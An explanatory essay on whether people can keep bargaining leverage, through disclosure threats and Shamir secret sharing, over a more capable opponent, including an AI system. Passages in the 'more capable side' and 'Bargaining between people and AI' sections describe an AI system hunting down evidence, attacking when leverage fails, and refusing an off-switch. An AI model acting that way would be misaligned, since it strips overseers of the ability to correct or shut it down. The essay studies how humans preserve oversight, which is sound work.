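# Can people keep bargaining leverage over a far more capable system that controls information?

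## What is bargaining leverage, and how does control of information reduce it?

Bargaining leverage is the ability to make the other side concede something because refusing would leave it worse off than conceding. A union has leverage over an employer when a strike would cost the employer more than the raise. *Bargaining with Consequences* (Kirgis, 2014) defines leverage as "power rooted in consequences" and distinguishes positive leverage, which comes from having something the other side wants and cannot easily get elsewhere, from negative leverage, which comes from being able to make the other side worse off.

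Damaging information is a form of negative leverage. An employee with copies of a falsified safety test can hurt a firm of ten thousand people, so the firm has a reason to treat that employee with care. But the copies protect the employee only if they reach someone and are believed. A sufficiently capable opponent might find them first, delete them, or persuade everyone that they are fakes.

Bargaining theory measures leverage by what each side ends up with if the talks fail, called the disagreement point. Business schools teach a closely related idea, the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, explains that both sides will accept a deal only if each prefers it to its own alternative, and that a better alternative often brings more bargaining power. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations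 involving threats, which let each side worsen the other's disagreement point. Because bargaining guarantees a weak party only its disagreement point, which the other side may have worsened, that party can sign a peaceful and voluntary agreement and still be worse off than if the two sides had never met, as Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

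A disclosure threat is a conditional promise to release damaging information if the other side attacks or breaks a deal. Suppose a tenant has photographs of dangerous wiring in her flat. Her landlord wants to evict her because he could earn $3,000 more from a new tenant. She tells him that her sister has copies and will send them to the city's building inspector if he does. Repairs and fines would then cost him $10,000. The threat changes his disagreement point, which is what he gets if they don't reach a deal, from a gain of $3,000 to a net loss of $7,000, so he lets her stay.

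She is asking only to keep what she has. If she demanded cash for her silence, many legal systems would treat that as blackmail. Kirgis's article is largely about when using leverage becomes that kind of coercion.

The landlord gives way only if he expects the sister to go through with it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asks why anyone makes the final concession in a negotiation and answers, "Because he thinks the other will not." Once the tenant has lost the flat, she gains nothing by reporting the wiring, so it is hard to make the threat believable. Even a threat that the landlord fully believes is worth only as much as the disclosure he expects to follow.

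### The more capable side

The opponent is the more capable side. It may be a state agency, a company using AI, or an AI system itself. These opponents differ in what they can do and what they stand to lose.

An intelligence service or police force can intercept messages and compel third parties to hand over records. In some countries it answers to courts and a legislature, and everywhere it employs people who may object to what it does. A company has weaker legal powers, but it may run the software its critics use to write and store documents. It risks lawsuits and the loss of customers.

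An AI system acting on its own goals would be a stranger opponent than an agency or firm. It may have no staff who could turn against it, and embarrassment alone may not harm it. Disclosure hurts it only if people can still respond, for instance by shutting it down or cutting off its computing power. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. Lessons from dealing with agencies and firms therefore apply fairly directly to those that use AI. They apply to an AI opponent only after adjusting for these differences, and beyond some point they may not apply at all. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that strategic models of conflict stop applying once AI is dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

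Any of these opponents may be far better than the people threatening it at watching others, breaking into computer systems, and shaping what others believe. But Schelling warned that intelligence, money and strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining, and observed that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. An opponent that watches closely will at least know that the photographs exist and are genuine.

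But watching the other side also allows what Schelling considered the best defence against a threat, which is to carry out the act it would forbid before anyone makes the threat. A landlord who reads the tenant's messages can change the locks on the day she first mentions the wiring, before she has made any copies. Schelling adds that a threat works only if it is received, so a side that can make itself unreachable or destroy the channel of communication may deter the threat altogether.

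A small experiment shows how a gap in capability affects ordinary haggling. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let agents built on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic's *Project Deal* also describes a parallel run, which the company kept secret from the participants, comparing its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, with its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes. Those with the weaker one did not know they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

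The losers in the experiment did not realize they were getting a bad deal, and that finding applies here. A side that cannot tell it is getting a bad deal may also overestimate its leverage. The experiment was about trading goods such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, so it is not evidence about surveillance or hacking.

### Five links

Schelling, borrowing an image from the journalist Walter Lippmann, says that a plate-glass window helps protect a jewellery store because anyone can break it, but not without causing an uproar. The window does little good if no one is within earshot, or if the burglar can convince the neighbours that somebody dropped a bottle. A threat to disclose information can likewise fail at several points, because five things have to happen for it to hurt the opponent.

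1. The evidence survives. The photographs still exist, unaltered, on the day the sister needs them.
2. The trigger fires. The sister finds out about the eviction, or some automatic arrangement registers it.
3. The holders release the evidence. A holder is a person or organisation that keeps a copy of the secret or a piece of it. The sister has to send the photographs and not take fright, or take money.
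4. An audience receives the evidence and believes it. The email gets through, and the inspector does not dismiss the pictures as fabrications.
5. Someone able to act does so. The inspector has the authority to fine the landlord, and uses it.

An opponent can break into computer systems, which mostly threatens the evidence and the trigger, or use persuasion on the holders, the audience and the officials. Surveillance helps it against all five, because the opponent has to learn who holds what before it can do much about the holders.

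The trigger is easy to overlook because people tend to imagine an attack that everybody notices. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies conflicts, above all in cyberspace, where the victim may not know who attacked or whether anyone did. Its example of an undetected attack is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. Similarly, a landlord can let the boiler fail every January until the tenant gives up and moves, which doesn't trigger her sister's promise to act on an eviction.

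### How much a threat is worth

Together, the five links determine the release probability, *r*, which is the chance that a disclosure happens and has its effect after the opponent attacks. A second probability, *f*, works against the weaker side. It is the chance of a false release, in which the information comes out and does its damage even though the opponent kept its side of the bargain. For example, the sister might misread a text message, or a thief might steal her laptop and post what is on it.

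Let *L* be what a disclosure costs the opponent. Let *c* be the value to the opponent of everything it gives up by complying, including whatever it would have gained by attacking. If it attacks, it expects to lose *r* × *L*. If it complies, it gives up *c* and still expects to lose *f* × *L*, because the secret may get out anyway. It complies only when *c* + *f* × *L* is no greater than *r* × *L*. The most it will concede is therefore

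(*r* − *f*) × *L*.

The economics of law enforcement contains the same result. In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) consider a person deciding whether to break a rule when courts make mistakes. The authorities detect people with probability *p*, and courts wrongly acquit a guilty person with probability ε<sub>A</sub> and wrongly convict an innocent one with probability ε<sub>C</sub>. The person offends only if the gain exceeds *p* × (1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>) times the fine. Here *p* × (1 − ε<sub>A</sub>) corresponds to *r*, and *p* × ε<sub>C</sub> to *f*. Both mistakes weaken deterrence, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png. Wrongful acquittals make offenders less likely to be fined. Wrongful convictions give people less reason to obey the rule, since they may have to pay the fine anyway.

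Baliga and colleagues likewise find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. But they also find that with several possible attackers, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if it is hard to identify who carried out the additional attacks detected. The formula leaves this out because it covers only a single opponent.

The formula also assumes that the opponent is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one in ten chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. An agency head who dreads a scandal more than the odds warrant would usually concede more than the formula predicts. The formula further assumes that the links are independent, so that *r* is the five separate chances multiplied together. The opponent decides using its own estimates of *r* and *f*, so a backup copy it doesn't know about can't deter it, even though the copy may lead to its punishment later.

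Set *L* at 100 and *f* at 0.05, and give all five links the same reliability:

| Chance that each link holds | Release probability *r* | Most the opponent will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 3 |

If each of the five links holds nine times in ten, the threat already loses nearly half of *L*. If each holds six times in ten, the threat is worth about 3. Reducing each link's reliability by a third therefore shrinks the concession by about 95 percent.

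In the tenant's case *L* is $10,000, so one unit in the table is $100, and letting her stay costs the landlord 30 units. He leaves her alone at 0.9 per link but evicts her at 0.8, although he still thinks there is a one in three chance that evicting her will cost him $10,000.

An opponent gains much more by weakening every link than by concentrating on one. If four links stay at 0.9 and only the fifth drops to 0.6, *r* is 0.39 and the threat is still worth 34. This is why an opponent that can watch, hack and persuade is much harder to bargain with than one that is only good at breaking in.

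Assuming that the links fail independently underestimates *r* if they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where five links with a reliability of 0.6 each always hold or fail as a group, *r* is 0.6 and the concession is 55 instead of 3. Real arrangements presumably fall between these two cases. However the failures are related, *r* cannot exceed the reliability of the weakest link, so perfect encryption does little to help a tenant if the inspector does not open his mail.

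With *f* at 0.05, the concession reaches zero when each link holds about 55 percent of the time. Below that, it turns negative and the threat endangers the person making it. The landlord then thinks the photographs are more likely to do damage if he leaves her alone than if he moves against her, so he has a reason to move against her even if she asks for nothing.

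## How can a threat to disclose be credible without exposing the evidence?

The tenant's threat is hard to believe because she would gain nothing by carrying it out after an eviction. Schelling distinguishes threats like hers from warnings, in which someone says what he would want to do anyway, such as fight if attacked.

Schelling observes that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing it. After evicting the tenant, the landlord can offer her $1,000 for the photographs. He is still $2,000 ahead, and she would rather have the money than send the photographs, since sending them no longer helps her. If he expects her to accept, the threat does not deter him from evicting her.

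Some threats avoid this problem because nobody expects the person making them to calculate whether to carry them out. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking whether that was the right policy. An employee who thinks the public has a right to know about a falsified safety test is similarly easy to believe when she threatens to disclose it. But her threat comes with a promise to keep quiet if her employer treats her well, and the conviction that makes the threat believable may lead the employer to doubt that promise.

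### Giving up the decision

Schelling's general answer is that the person making the threat should give up the choice of whether to carry it out. He borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident. If one driver speeds up so much that he cannot stop, and the other driver realizes it, the other has to yield. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock, so threatening the driver is pointless.

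An automatic release can make a tenant's threat to disclose secret photographs credible, but only if she cannot stop it after her landlord evicts her. If the photographs go out unless she logs in each week, the landlord can evict her and then pay her to keep logging in.

The other method is to hand the decision to somebody with different incentives. Schelling's example is car insurance. A private motorist may not bother to sue over a small claim, but an insurer has a reason to, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The weakness of delegation is that the other side can pay off the third party. In another of Schelling's examples, a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The landlord can make the sister a similar offer. Using several third parties makes this more expensive,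 since he has to find and pay all of them.

A journalist would be harder to buy off than the sister, because a journalist wants the story. But the journalist would want it just as much if the landlord behaved well, so choosing someone eager to publish also raises the chance that the evidence is released when it shouldn't be. A better agent is one who gains from following instructions exactly, such as a law firm that would lose its clients if it published too early or failed to publish at all.

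Giving up the decision has other drawbacks. The tenant can no longer call off the release if the eviction notice turns out to be a clerical error or the landlord later offers a generous settlement. And if the landlord committed himself to evicting her before he heard of the arrangement, it only guarantees that both of them lose.

The terms of the threat also have to be rigid. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible and attaching the threat to visible acts, because the opponent will notice any loophole. But a precise rule also shows an opponent how to stay just inside it, as the landlord does when he lets the boiler fail instead of evicting anyone. To deal with this, Schelling suggests dividing the threat into small steps, so that a man who means to kick a dog faces a modest penalty for each step he takes towards the dog. The tenant could send the inspector one photograph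 each time the heating fails, and the first few would also show the landlord that she means to carry out her threat.

A secret can't always be released one piece at a time. The first photograph may bring an inspector who finds everything, and after that the remaining photographs could do the landlord little further harm.

### Showing and hiding

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth after a nuclear attack, but tells no one about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a real military problem. Unlike a tank, a method for disabling enemy missiles may stop working once the enemy understands which flaw it exploits.

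Keeping such a method secret preserves it but deters nobody, and demonstrating it invites countermeasures. An opponent would probably not believe a mere announcement. If opponents went easier on people who said they had damaging evidence, everyone would say so, including those with nothing, and the statement would carry no information. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* proves a version of this result for states that announce what they would fight over. A signal is informative only if sending it has a drawback that would put off a bluffer.

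Green and Long suggest two tests for deciding whether to reveal a capability: whether it is unique and how easily the opponent could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans took years to recover part of the advantage. By contrast, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The technique was hardly unique, and Green and Long think the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to signal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and doubt that the rival can respond.

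If the landlord learns what is in the photographs, he can repair the wiring, and every copy loses its value at once. Showing the evidence is therefore risky, even though the first test seems to favour it because a file is easy to copy. The tenant has two secrets, what the evidence is and where the copies are, and she can lose her leverage if the landlord learns either.

The second test mostly favours hiding. The Americans could safely reveal their intercepts because the other side was slow. An intelligence agency may be slow too, but a highly capable AI system might search for every copy within hours of learning that the evidence existed.

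A middle course is to show what a capability can do but hide how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them misleading technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. But the Americans were the better-informed side, helped by a dossier listing what Soviet spies were looking for. People facing an opponent that watches and persuades better than they do should not count on fooling it about details.

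### Proving possession

The simplest way to prove that you have evidence is to show a sample of it. If the tenant sends the landlord one photograph, he knows that she had that photograph when she sent it, but he has to guess about the rest. He also learns which room she photographed and can send an electrician to fix the problem there. In an office, a firm can use a sample page to identify the leaker if it logs who opens each document or gives every recipient a slightly different version.

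Publishing a hash of the evidence reveals less than publishing the evidence itself. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An employee who publishes the hash of a memo today can later show that the memo existed by this date.

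However, the hash either helps her employer identify her or gives it no proof that she has the memo. If the firm has an identical copy of the memo, it can hash all its files, find the match, and look up who opened that file. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the memo before hashing it. But then the firm can't link the hash to the memo until she reveals the string, and a bluffer could publish something that looks just like her hash.

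A hash also doesn't show that she still has the memo. To check this, the firm can send her a new random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the memo. Only someone with access to the memo at that moment can answer. But she has to tell the firm which memo she means, and the firm can try to trace her messages.

For a large archive, she can combine hashes with samples. Suppose she publishes a hash for each page of a 400-page file, using a different random string for each. The firm then picks five pages at random, and she reveals them. If only half of her pages were genuine, she would pass about 3 percent of the time. If nine-tenths were genuine, she would pass 59 percent of the time, so passing is weak evidence that she has the one page that matters.

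A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers can build one for essentially any statement whose proof a computer can check quickly, so the statement has to be exact. Many mail servers digitally sign outgoing messages, so an employee could in principle prove that she holds an email signed by the firm's server and containing the words "failed brake test". She could not prove in this way that the firm lied, because no program can check that. The statement itself can also help the firm identify her, since if six people received emails containing those words, the firm has only six people to investigate.

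All of these methods show that somebody has the evidence. But what the opponent will concede depends on *r*, the chance that a disclosure happens and works. The opponent may be sure that the tenant has the photographs and also sure that it can get them back.

### Publishing the design and hiding the holders

To raise the opponent's estimate of *r*, the weaker side has to show that the arrangement would survive an attack. One way is to publish how it works and keep only the holders' names secret. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A good design would still work after the opponent had studied it, so it would be more like Green and Long's tank than their missile trick.

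It is hard to prove that the hidden holders exist. Signed statements from nine anonymous people would not be enough, because one person could invent all nine. A respected outsider could meet the holders and vouch for them, but would then know all their names and become the obvious person to watch, hack or persuade. It seems more promising to combine a few well-known holders, who make the scheme believable, with some unnamed ones, who make it hard to destroy. Even so, the opponent may give the unnamed ones little weight.

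Hidden arrangements also tend to work less well than their owners think. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) warns that a completely secret weapon may underperform or even fail because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. People holding evidence could rehearse by releasing a harmless file. That would test the release process and might impress the opponent, but an opponent watching the network would also see who sent what to whom.

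Some vagueness can help the weaker side. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that states sometimes reveal part of a capability so that rivals devote resources to countermeasures without fully understanding it. An opponent that doesn't know whether the evidence has nine holders or ninety has to keep searching. This is less of a burden for an AI system that needs few resources to search.

### The buyer's problem

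Even if the opponent believes the threat, it still has to decide whether giving in will prevent disclosure. Schelling writes that when a kidnapper wants to free his prisoner, both may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to silence and not find one. It is similarly hard to prove that no copies of a file remain. The tenant can delete the photographs in front of the landlord, but he can't see the copies she made last week.

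PowerSchool, a school software company, discovered in December 2024 that its data had been stolen and paid the attacker to delete it. The company told its clients that it had observed the deletion and expected no further spread (Dissent, 2025, *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand*). By May 2025, someone was sending extortion demands to individual school districts. PowerSchool confirmed that the demands used data from the December theft, according to TechRadar's *PowerSchool hackers return, and may not have deleted stolen data as promised*.

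Buyers respond to this risk in different ways. *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand* (Coker, September 2026) reports that Berlin refused to pay the Rhysida group, which then published data that reportedly included highly sensitive emergency plans. A small American county paid the group Kairos $1 million, down from $3 million, after 28 days of negotiation over 1.6 million stolen files (SC Media, *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos*, 2026). The county was paying only to prevent publication, since nobody ever firmly linked Kairos to file-locking software. Doubts about whether Kairos would delete the files may have lowered the price, though ordinary haggling could also explain the drop.

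An opponent that would concede at most 95 to prevent a disclosure should refuse a demand for 30 if it expects three more of the same size, because the four demands would total 120.

People who only want protection are in a better position than these criminals, because they aren't making a one-time sale. The tenant stays silent each month in return for the landlord leaving her alone, so she doesn't need to delete the photographs or convince him that she has. Schelling likewise suggests dividing large bargains into small consecutive ones, so that neither side risks much at a time. The landlord still has to worry that she will ask for more next year.

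Some of the measures that make a disclosure threat believable also make it harder to trust that the evidence will stay private after a deal. Every extra copy gives the evidence a better chance of surviving, but also adds another person who might use it. Change Healthcare, an American health company, reportedly paid $22 million to attackers who had stolen data on more than 100 million people. According to Schwartz, one of the attackers then fell out with his group and threatened to leak the data again. Keeping the holders' identities secret adds to the problem, because anonymous holders are hard to sue. Schelling calls the right to be sued "the power to make a promise", because nobody will trade with a party they can't hold to its word.

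### Striking before the scheme is complete

Disclosure is wasteful because the landlord loses $10,000 and the tenant gets nothing, so there should be some deal that both prefer. Fearon makes the same argument about war. In his example, two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Yet states do fight, and Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might.

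One reason bargaining can fail is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both states in the example were certain of victory, each would insist on at least $80, and no split would satisfy both. Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence, and sharing it might have persuaded Russia to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's announcements alone, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia defeat it. A person with hidden copies of a file is in much the same position, because revealing where the copies are could make the threat to disclose credible but could also help the system get rid of them.

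The other reason is that a side may be unable to bind itself to a promise, which makes an unfinished scheme dangerous. Suppose the opponent would lose 100 from disclosure and the chance of a false release is 0.05. While the holders are still receiving their copies, *r* is 0.17. Once everything is in place, *r* will be 0.59 and the weaker side can demand up to 54. The opponent could therefore lose 59 by waiting, including the 5 it expects to lose from a false release. It expects to lose 17 by attacking now, so it attacks.

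If the weaker side could bind itself never to ask for more than 10, the opponent would lose only 15 by waiting. It would then have no reason to attack, and both sides would be better off. But once the scheme is finished, nothing stops the weaker side from asking for more. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state likewise attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

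Automatic release could help here if its terms were fixed in advance. If the evidence is published only after an eviction, and the tenant cannot change that condition, she cannot use it to demand a lower rent. The landlord would still have to believe that she has no other copies, which is the same problem as with deletion.

The weaker side can also try to finish its preparations before announcing anything, but this protects it only if the opponent isn't already watching. If the weaker side expects a raid, it also has a reason to publish first, before it loses the evidence. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. He shows that peace can't hold without outside enforcement if striking first improves a side's odds by more than the combined costs of fighting. He doubts this happens often, and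 thinks the advantage of striking first more commonly narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

### Bargaining between people and AI

Goldstein argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He is writing about war, but most of his reasons also apply to a threat to disclose.

Several difficulties concern information. A test score does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict. AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and there is no record of past conflicts with them. Goldstein concedes that these difficulties alone need not cause disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure. But he expects people and AI systems to analyse evidence differently, and people to be overconfident because many will not take AI seriously as an opponent. Suppose that people put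 *r* at 0.59 and demand 40, while the AI system puts it at 0.2. With the same costs as before, the AI system will concede no more than 15, so it attacks, although people thought they were safe.

The commitment problem may be worse with an AI system than in the previous example, where the weaker side was growing stronger. An AI system may improve much faster than any scheme against it, and a promise to leave people alone lasts only as long as their leverage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the related question of how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that penalties which look large today may look trivial to a much more powerful actor, and that its intentions may change as its power grows. They still think reassurance is possible if the other side is uncertain about what the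 powerful actor can do and wants to do. The other side may need only enough confidence not to attack first.

People could try to renegotiate as the system improves. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can adjust to gradual shifts in power, but Goldstein expects some gains in AI to be sudden. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how quickly they improve.

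He also points out that some bargains are unstable because they change the balance of power. In his example, an AI system that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so it has reason to refuse. People have the same reason not to trade away an off-switch they already have, because disclosure hurts an AI system only if someone can still act on it.

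## What does splitting a secret among many holders guarantee?

Extra copies make evidence harder to destroy but easier to leak. Splitting a secret among several holders, instead of giving each a full copy, changes how many people it takes to destroy or leak it.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five who must not get in, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir uses algebra instead. The person who has the secret, called the dealer, turns it into pieces called shares and gives one to each holder. Any group that reaches a chosen size, called the threshold, can rebuild the secret, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

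### How the scheme works

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. If the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, three points on the curve are enough to find it. Two are not enough, because many parabolas pass through any two points.

Suppose a dealer wants to split the number 7 among five holders with a threshold of 3.

1. She picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 11. She does all her arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 15 becomes 4 and 33 becomes 0.
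2. She picks two random numbers from 0 to 10, say 3 and 5, and writes down the polynomial 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*².
3. She works out its value for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In ordinary arithmetic she would get 15, 33, 61, 99 and 147. Modulo 11 these are 4, 0, 6, 0 and 4, and she gives one to each holder in order.
4. She deletes the secret and the polynomial.

To rebuild the secret, the first three holders multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results. They get 3(4) − 3(0) + 1(6) = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The multipliers come from a standard formula for fitting a curve through given points, and they depend only on which holders take part. Holders 1, 4 and 5 would use 9, 2 and 1 and get 9(4) + 2(0) + 1(4) = 40, which is also 7 modulo 11.

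Now suppose an opponent has stolen the first two shares, 4 and 0. It can work out that the secret is 12 plus the third share, which modulo 11 is the same as the third share plus 1. But the third share could be any whole number from 0 to 10. If it is 6, the secret is 7, and if it is 10, the secret is 0. For each possible secret, exactly one polynomial fits the stolen shares, and all eleven polynomials are equally likely because the dealer chose her two numbers at random.

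More computing power therefore doesn't help an opponent. If it tries every polynomial, it ends up with the same eleven candidates it started with. Most encryption is weaker in this respect. Someone who tried every key would recognise the right one, so the encryption is safe only because trying them all would take too long.

The remainders are essential. Without them, the first two shares would be 15 and 33, and an opponent who knew the dealer used whole numbers from 0 to 10 could narrow the secret to 3, 5, 7 or 9.

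A dealer can split a longer secret by cutting it into blocks and splitting each one, and each share is then at most as long as the secret. For a large archive, she would usually encrypt the files with a random key and split only the key, so the archive's secrecy depends on ordinary encryption. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) points out that sending the shares over the internet also makes secrecy depend on encryption, because an opponent that recorded the messages and later broke their encryption would have the shares. The guarantee against unlimited computing power holds in full only if the dealer splits the evidence itself and hands out the shares in person.

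### Reading and suppressing

An opponent may want to read the secret, or to suppress it by preventing anyone from rebuilding it. With nine holders and a threshold of three, the opponent needs three shares to read the secret but must destroy or block seven to suppress it, so that fewer than three remain.

Suppose the opponent gains control of each holder's share independently, with a probability of 0.2 if it is fairly weak and 0.8 if it is very strong. With nine holders, its chances are:

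| Threshold | Shares needed to read | Shares needed to suppress | Reads (at 0.2) | Suppresses (at 0.2) | Suppresses (at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain copies) | 1 | 9 | 87% | 0.00005% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 26% | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.03% | 26% | 99.97% |

Shamir recommends splitting a cryptographic key into something like nine shares, any five of which can recover it. The owner can then recover the key even if four shares are destroyed, and thieves can't reconstruct it even if they obtain four of the remaining five. That makes sense for someone who fears loss and theft equally.

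A firm that falsified a safety test already knows what the test showed, so it learns little from reading the secret, except perhaps which version leaked and therefore who leaked it. It mainly wants to suppress the evidence, and the table suggests that the best defence against this is the lowest threshold, which means giving each holder a plain copy. The landlord gains more from reading the secret, because he can repair the wiring once he knows what the photographs show. Who can read the file also matters if it names people whom publication would endanger.

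The other reason to have a threshold is that holders may release the evidence when they shouldn't. Suppose each of the nine has a 5 percent chance of wrongly publishing. With plain copies, the chance of a false release, *f*, is 37 percent. With a threshold of 3, it is 0.8 percent, because at least three holders have to make the same mistake.

The most an opponent will concede is (*r* − *f*) × *L*. If *L* is again 100 and everything else works perfectly, the weak opponent will concede up to 63 with plain copies and up to 99 with a threshold of 3. The strong opponent will concede up to 50 with plain copies but only 25 with a threshold of 3. So a threshold gives more leverage than plain copies until the opponent can reach most of the holders, and less after that.

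Adding holders helps more. With thirty holders and a threshold of 3, the strong opponent's chance of suppressing the secret falls from 74 percent to 4 percent. The chance of a false release rises to 19 percent, and the threat is worth 77. But thirty trustworthy people are hard to find and hide. The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently, which they won't if, for example, they all use the same flawed software.

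### False shares and stolen shares

Shamir's scheme relies on the holders to hand in their real shares. If the third holder hands in 7 instead of 6, the group gets 12 + 7 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11, with no sign of an error. Only the liar knows to subtract 1, and so only the liar learns the secret. Bellare, Dai and Rogaway (2020), who set out to help journalists and whistleblowers, mention the risk of recovering a wrong secret as one reason the plain scheme is unsuitable for them.

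Spare shares can expose a false one. If all five holders take part and one share is false, the other four fall on a single parabola and the false one doesn't. But an opponent that has been suppressing the secret may have left only three shares, too few for this check.

Verifiable secret sharing lets people check each share separately. In the version that Kacsmar and colleagues describe, the dealer disguises the numbers in her polynomial by raising a fixed base to the power of each, then publishes the results. In the example, she could use powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after eleven steps, so 7, 3 and 5 become 13, 8 and 9. To check the third holder's share, anyone can work out 13 × 8³ × 9⁹, which is 18 modulo 23, and compare it with 2 raised to the power of the share. A share of 6 passes because it also gives 18, while a share of 7 gives 13 and fails.

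In this tiny example, anyone can undo the disguise by trying eleven powers. With the much larger numbers in real systems, nobody has a practical way to do it on today's computers. Secrecy therefore depends on an assumption about computing power that the plain scheme didn't need. The secret also has to be impossible to guess, like a random key, because an opponent can disguise its own guesses and compare them with the published number. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen devised a variant that hides the secret even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but in that variant a dealer with enough computing power could hand out false shares that pass the check.

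All the holders have to see the same published numbers when they check their shares. Kacsmar and colleagues remark that publishing through a trusted Twitter account might be good enough against a weak adversary but not against a powerful one. An opponent that controls what people read could show each holder a different set of numbers. A share that passes the check is consistent with the others, but the dealer could still have split a forged document.

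An opponent could steal shares slowly, perhaps one a year, until it has enough to recover the secret. Shamir noticed that the dealer can prevent this by periodically replacing the shares with new ones from a different polynomial that hides the same secret, since shares from different polynomials can't be combined. Cryptographers now call this proactive secret sharing, and the holders can do it without rebuilding the secret.

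Somebody chooses a polynomial that hides 0, such as *x* + *x*², and sends each of the five holders one of its values, which are 2, 6, 1, 9 and 8 modulo 11. The holders add these to their old shares and get 6, 6, 7, 9 and 1. The first three new shares still give the right answer: 3(6) − 3(6) + 7 = 7. But an opponent that combines the first two old shares with the third new one gets 8 instead of 7.

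Suppose an opponent has a 5 percent chance each month of stealing any given share in a 3-of-9 scheme. Without renewal, it has an 86 percent chance of collecting three different shares within a year. If the holders renew their shares every month, it has to steal three in the same month, and its chance over the year falls to about 10 percent.

Renewal works only if the holders erase their old shares. Whoever prepares the update must also be trustworthy, because an opponent that knows the update's values can bring its stolen shares up to date. In the original design, every holder contributes an update, so no single holder knows the total. Kacsmar and colleagues simplify this by letting any single holder prepare an update for everyone, and holders who distrust that update can issue another.

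The holders can also exclude someone they no longer trust by leaving that person out of an update, and some later schemes pass the secret to an entirely new group. But regular messages between the holders help a watchful opponent identify them. Renewal also doesn't protect against suppression, because a holder who has lost a share has nothing to add the update to.

### Holders who take bribes

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) see a major shortcoming in classical schemes for splitting a secret, which rely on a certain fraction of the participants staying honest even if they would profit from leaking.

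The landlord gains $3,000 by evicting the tenant, so he will spend at most that on bribes. If she has split her photographs among nine holders so that any three can reconstruct them, he has to bribe seven holders and can offer each about $430. If reconstruction took seven holders, he would have to bribe only three and could offer each $1,000. The holders he bribes don't have to do anything except say they lost the memory stick when asked for it.

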